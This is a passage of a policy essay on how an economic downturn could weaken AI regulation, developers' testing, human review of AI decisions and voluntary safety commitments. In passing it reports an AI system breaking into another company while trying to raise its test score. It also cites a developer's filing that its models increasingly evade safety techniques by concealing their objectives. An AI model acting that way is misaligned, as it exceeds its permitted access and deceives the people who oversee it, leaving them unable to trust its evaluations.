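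Trump later said he had prevented a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) notes that Nvidia's share price gives that claim only mixed support. It also reports that senior White House officials think a government stake in Nvidia deserves serious attention.

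The episode cost taxpayers nothing and concerned one executive, so it does not show that the government would rescue a failing AI developer. Trump also had a personal interest, since he held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025. But if the administration intervened in a growing economy because it feared a fall in share prices, it would probably feel more pressure to intervene in a recession.

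The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) already asks Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. That promise would be hard to keep if failing AI companies threatened banks or insurers. A government might then rescue the lenders, and part of the benefit would go to the AI companies that owed them money.

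A government that rescued an AI developer could attach new rules to the money. In 2008 and 2009, the US government took shares in the banks it helped and limited their executives' pay, and it made General Motors restructure in exchange for loans. A developer that needed public money would have little power to refuse outside testing or a duty to fund retraining. But the government would have to set these conditions before it paid, when it would be in the greatest hurry.

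Other governments face similar pressure but start from different rules. The European Union's AI Act treats systems that help employers choose, manage or dismiss staff as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, but it does not stop employers from replacing workers with AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months to make compliance easier for companies, and a recession would strengthen the case for delay. South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation in 2017, which raised the cost of replacing workers without the government having to define AI.

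Some of China's rules are no looser than those of the countries that fear falling behind it. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities publicized in late 2025, arbitrators decided that a company could not legally dismiss an employee solely because it had replaced the employee's job with AI.

### Rules written after earlier crises

In the 2008 financial crisis, the American government rescued the financial system long before reforming it. Congress approved $700 billion for the rescue in October 2008, less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. President Obama signed the main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010. The act left many details to regulators, who took until December 2013 to finish the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money.

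By 2018, most voters had stopped following bank regulation but the banks had not, and Congress relaxed the rules for many medium-sized banks that year. Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the change, failed in 2023. AI rules written in a recession could weaken in the same way, particularly if they left regulators to decide later what counts as an AI-related layoff or a taxable token.

Congress can act faster when a scandal has a clear cause. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 amid accounting fraud, Congress took less than eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate accounting rules. Job losses in a recession would have several causes, so a slow and disputed response like the one after 2008 seems more likely. Congress might respond faster to a disaster that people could trace to one AI developer.

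Lawmakers in a crisis also favor ideas that already exist. In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect borrowers, and Dodd-Frank created one three years later. The bills now in Congress are unlikely to pass soon, but lawmakers may take them up in a recession because they are already written.

### Job rules and AI safety

Most of these proposals would do little to stop AI systems from causing accidents, helping criminals or escaping human control. A report on layoffs does not show whether a model is safe, and a company could pay a tax on tokens and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

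Some rules meant to protect jobs could indirectly reduce these risks. Keeping people in health care and other sensitive work would leave someone able to notice AI's mistakes. Limits on data centers could slow the training of more powerful models and give developers more time to test them, unless the training moved to countries with weaker rules.

Other rules could make AI less safe. A tax on tokens would also apply when a developer runs a second model to check the first, so developers that run such checks would pay more unless the law exempted the checks. A tax of 2 or 3 percent would hardly discourage them, but the much higher rates needed to slow automation could. A government that owned shares in a developer would lose money by delaying an unsafe model, and it would be most tempted to allow the release in a recession, when it needed the money.

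Congress also has limited time, and popular economic measures may crowd out safety rules. In September 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on broader AI regulation was expected soon, even as the House prepared to vote on data-center costs. The House then passed the data-center bill by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). This is only weak evidence of crowding out, because lawmakers might have failed to agree on AI regulation anyway. But voting for lower electricity bills is much easier than settling how a developer should test a model.

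Lawmakers could combine AI safety rules with measures on jobs. Gates's essay calls for both a tax on tokens and tighter testing of AI systems that could help bioterrorists, according to TechSpot. Rep. Obernolte's draft House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, already has sections on transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Supporters could try to attach these to a jobs bill that was likely to pass. Dodd-Frank, passed in response to the financial crisis, included an unrelated rule on minerals from war zones in central Africa.

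## How a downturn would change the care taken in deploying AI

Careful deployment means testing AI models, releasing them in stages, monitoring how people use them and having people review their output. This takes time and money, and few laws require it. In a recession, the amount of care would therefore depend largely on what AI developers and their customers could afford and whether regulators could make them do more.

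### What developers do in good times

Anthropic has put off training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related projects. Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it would also pause general releases of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve.

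OpenAI paused training too, after its AI broke into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic could easily afford its delay. It had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Before that, it had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

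But Anthropic has committed to pay about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but it still made an operating loss, largely because it spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice.

Safety salaries are small next to these sums. If each of the 100 reassigned employees cost $1 million a year, the total would be 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on short-term computing in that one quarter. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which is too vague for an outsider to check. A developer short of money would save little by dismissing safety staff, but could gain much more by releasing models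 sooner or using less computing for tests.

### Airlines and workplaces

Airlines are a useful comparison because their accidents are rare, serious and well recorded. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances of 35 large passenger airlines with their accident and incident rates between 1957 and 1986. Airlines had more accidents when they were less profitable, and the link was stronger for smaller carriers. The link may not be causal, though, because worsening management could reduce both profits and safety.

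Other studies from that period had conflicting results. Golbe found little relationship between airlines' profits and their safety. Talley and Bossert found that profits were related to maintenance spending, but maintenance spending had no significant link to accidents. Beard found that trucking companies' finances mattered for safety, while Feinstein found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety at nuclear power plants. Inspectors watch nuclear plants much more closely than trucks, which may explain the difference.

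Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that accidents at large US airlines between 1990 and 2007 were most common when airlines were close to their profit targets and less common when they were far above or below them (Dawn 2015). There were 915 accidents in that period, according to BYU News. Caskey and Ozel found that workplace injuries also rose at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts. By analogy, an AI developer might be more tempted to skip a test if doing so would let it reach its quarterly target than if it was certain to miss the target anyway.

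The best evidence that a lack of money itself reduces care comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which used injury records for individual workplaces from an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. Injury rates rose when companies had more debt or suddenly lost cash, and fell when companies received unexpected cash. An earlier version, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), used cash shocks that plausibly had nothing to do with how safely a workplace operated, so bad management is a less likely explanation. It also found that the shocks had larger effects at companies with more debt.

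Companies' value fell substantially as injury rates rose, so they did not necessarily gain from the extra risk. Wardlaw told Insurance Journal (2016) that injuries do long-term damage but that "on a quarter-to-quarter basis, those debts have to be paid". Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened when companies broke loan conditions, a breach that gives lenders more control over spending.

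Debt may not be the whole explanation. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell significantly after private equity firms bought companies, even though these purchases usually add debt. They suggest that the new owners relieved managers of short-term pressure to perform. Anthropic has just moved the other way, from private investors to the stock market.

The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI, but their size does not. A factory that neglects safety may see more injuries within months, while a developer that shortens its tests may see no accident for years, so it gets less warning. Poor factory safety also mainly harms the company's own staff, whereas a misused AI model can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. Both differences make it easier to cut back on care. But a famous AI developer could lose far more customers after one bad accident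 than a factory would after an injury.

### Technology firms' safety teams in 2022 and 2023

Technology companies went through a slump in 2022 and 2023, when interest rates rose and online advertising weakened, although the US economy kept growing. Many laid off staff from their trust and safety teams, which handle abuse, fraud and illegal content.

Twitter, now X, made some of the deepest cuts after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 using about $13 billion in debt. By May 2023, it had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent worldwide and its safety engineers from 279 to 55, according to figures it gave Australia's online safety regulator. The company's median response time to reports of hateful conduct rose by 20 percent for public posts and 75 percent for direct messages.

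Twitter's case doesn't isolate the effect of money trouble, because Musk also wanted looser moderation. In March 2023, while making large profits, Microsoft dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team, which had once had about 30 people. The newsletter Platformer reported that executives had been pressing to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft continued its responsible AI work in a separate office, but competition seems to have been enough to shrink a safety team without any shortage of money.

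### Developers short of cash

Like automating, delaying a new AI model can cost less in a slump because the company gives up less profit while it waits. But a company short of cash may still be unable to afford the delay.

Delaying a new model's release could cost a developer less in a slump than in a good year and still bankrupt it. Suppose the model would bring in $600 million a month in a good year and $300 million in a slump, while the developer's other business breaks even. Three more months of testing would cost $1.8 billion in the good year and $900 million in the slump. But suppose that in the slump the developer has $500 million in cash and owes a data-center owner $1 billion in three months. It can pay if it releases the model now, but it will default if it waits.

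Competition makes it harder for AI developers to slow down. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all developers might prefer to slow down together, but each gains by continuing while the others wait. When customers are cutting costs and rivals are offering discounts, a developer that releases its model late could lose customers for good.

Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several developers able to check on one another (Quartz, 2026). Mowshowitz read its October stock market filing in much the same way. Yet in November Anthropic delayed its own training, a smaller step than the pause it had argued against. If a developer can become more cautious within months, it can presumably reverse that just as quickly.

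A developer might also replace some of its own safety researchers with AI. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic warns in the filing that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Cutting staff would leave fewer people able to notice if that happened. The savings would be small, but a company hurrying to release a model might care more that AI could work faster.

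### Customers who cut the people checking AI

An insurer that replaces claims clerks with AI may keep some of them to check the AI's decisions. In a recession, it could lay off those clerks too.

Suppose an insurer's AI handles 50,000 claims a year and makes serious mistakes in 1,000 of them. Ten reviewers, who cost $600,000 a year in total, catch 800 of the mistakes. Each missed mistake costs the insurer $1,000 in complaints and compensation two years later, so the reviewers' work saves it $800,000 at that point. At 10 percent interest, that saving is worth about $661,000 today, which is more than the reviewers cost. At 16 percent, it is worth about $595,000, and the insurer saves money by dismissing them. Wardlaw described the same problem, in which the salaries are due now and the harm comes later.

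The calculation leaves out what the mistakes cost the claimants. If each mistake also costs a claimant $1,000, the reviewers prevent $1.6 million of harm a year. They are then clearly worth keeping at either interest rate, but the insurer still has a reason to dismiss them.

The insurer might instead dismiss five and have the rest check everything. Each claim would then get about 12 minutes of a reviewer's time instead of 24. A person would still formally approve every decision, but the reviewers would probably approve more of them without looking closely. The insurer would also struggle to rebuild the team later if it had stopped hiring the junior clerks who eventually learn to spot a bad claim.

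A slump could make firms more careful with AI if they keep staff they do not currently need, because clerks with little else to do can check AI's work at almost no extra cost. Firms are most likely to keep these staff in countries with short-time work schemes, or when managers expect the slump to be brief. Firms could also save money by switching to freely downloadable models that they run themselves. These models can be adequate, but no developer is watching for misuse.

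### Regulators with less money

Most American states have to balance their budgets, so they usually cut spending when tax revenue falls. In 2009, California made many state employees take up to three unpaid days off a month. The state now has one of the main American laws on frontier AI safety, SB 53, and similar cuts would leave fewer people to enforce it. A recession could also help enforcement, because experts laid off by AI companies might accept a government salary, but an agency with a hiring freeze could not employ them.

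Governments can also tell regulators to put growth first. In January 2025, when the British economy was barely growing, the government replaced the chair of its competition authority because it wanted regulators to do more for growth. An AI regulator under similar pressure might keep its full budget but approve models faster, which would be harder for the public to notice than a budget cut.

### Reasons care could increase

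If investors stopped paying for ever larger models, as they might in an AI investment bust, developers would train fewer of them and have longer to study each one. A delay would also use up less of a company's lead. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If each generation of models took a year instead of six months, six weeks would be about an eighth of the cycle instead of almost a quarter.

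Slower data-center construction would have a similar effect, but only on future models. Companies could still use existing data centers to run existing models, perhaps more cheaply than before. A bust could therefore give researchers more time to make the next model safe while customers used the current ones more widely and checked them less.

Safety researchers outside AI companies might lose funding at the same time. Some depend on donations from people who made their money in technology, and a fall in AI share prices would leave those donors with less to give. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a charitable fund that had supported many AI safety projects collapsed with it.

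Fear of lawsuits is another reason for developers to be careful. California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. But this fear weakens as a company approaches bankruptcy, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost it $50 billion. Its expected loss is $500 million, so it has reason to spend up to that much on prevention. If a bust cut its value to $5 billion, its expected loss would be only $50 million, although the accident would do as much harm. Insurance may not cover the difference. Anthropic said in its filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

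Public opinion favors care. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI's development. That might change in a recession. Kahn and Kotchen found in 2010 that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". But unlike with climate change, many people may blame AI for their job losses, and they might then support limits on it more strongly, though mainly limits that protect jobs.

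### Which commitments would bind in a slump

Most of Anthropic's recent steps are voluntary, as Amodei acknowledges. The table shows what would hold the company to each commitment if it ran short of money.

| Commitment | What holds Anthropic to it |
|---|---|
| Delaying training until January | Its own decision |
| Pausing general releases until misuse filters improve | Its own decision |
| Letting outside evaluators work inside the company | Its own promise |
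| Assessing risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy, with the final decision usually made by the chief executive and one other officer |
| Following the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish | State law, though the company can revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| Balancing profit against the public benefit | Delaware law, though directors have wide discretion |
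| Letting a trust choose most of the board | The company's charter, unless founders and shareholders dissolve the trust |

Even the legal duties leave companies a lot of freedom. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than eight minutes in the third quarter. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

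The trust is the strongest internal check, because it has no financial stake in the company and can appoint four of the seven directors. Dissolving it would require all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders to agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over safety. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. If a bust cut the share price by 60 percent, they would lose about $139 billion, and some might see a delayed release as a threat to the rest. Amodei has said the company will not give in to business pressure, but it has not yet faced a slump as a public company.

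Outside shareholders could do little to defend the trust. To enforce its terms in court, they would need to hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of votes for a year before suing and throughout the case (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

Anthropic's policy requires explicit approval from both the board and the trust if the company wants to go ahead mainly because rivals' models already create similar risks. This rule could matter more in a price war, because that argument would be most tempting when rivals were cutting their own tests. The rule is only company policy, though, so Anthropic can change it.

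### Rules to set before a recession

A law can require a qualified person to make certain decisions regardless of a company's finances. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, so a licensed professional has to decide. To prevent reviewers from approving everything the AI recommends, a rule could limit how many cases each person handles in a day, and inspectors could insert known mistakes to see how many the reviewers catch.

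The cost depends on how many decisions the rule covers. In the insurer example, reviewing every claim costs $12 per claim, or $750 for each mistake caught. If half of the mistakes were in the riskiest tenth of claims, reviewing only those claims would cost $60,000 and catch 400 mistakes, at $150 each. But the review would miss the other half of the mistakes, and someone would have to identify the riskiest claims in advance.

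A developer could set aside money for safety that managers may not spend on anything else. A budget set as a share of revenue would be simple, but it would shrink in a slump. A reserve built up in good years would be more reliable. American nuclear plant operators already do something similar, paying into separate trust funds for the eventual dismantling of their reactors.

A promise without such protection can fail even in a boom. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling very advanced AI. People familiar with the team later told Fortune that the team never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024. A legally separate reserve would be harder to divert, but it would tie up cash that might save a struggling company. Managers could label ordinary product work as safety work, so an outside auditor would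 have to check the spending.

**Release rules.** A developer or a government could decide which test results would stop a release before anyone knows how much a delay would cost. Sharma suggests that boards should also have their finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, and set consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard. Such a rule would delay some safe and useful models. It would cost a struggling developer most, unless its rivals had to follow the same rule.

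That is a reason to make the rule a law. Amodei proposes legislation that would include testing, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up, and that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. Serious penalties would be easier to pass before a recession than during one, when developers could argue that fines would lead to job losses. The regulator could fund itself with fees from developers, so that a fall in tax revenue would not reduce its staff. The fees would have to be set several years ahead, or they would shrink if the industry did.

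The tests are the weakest part of any release rule. Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment. So a dangerous model could pass the tests. Releasing each model to a small group of customers first would give developers a chance to catch some of what the tests missed, but it would delay most of the revenue.
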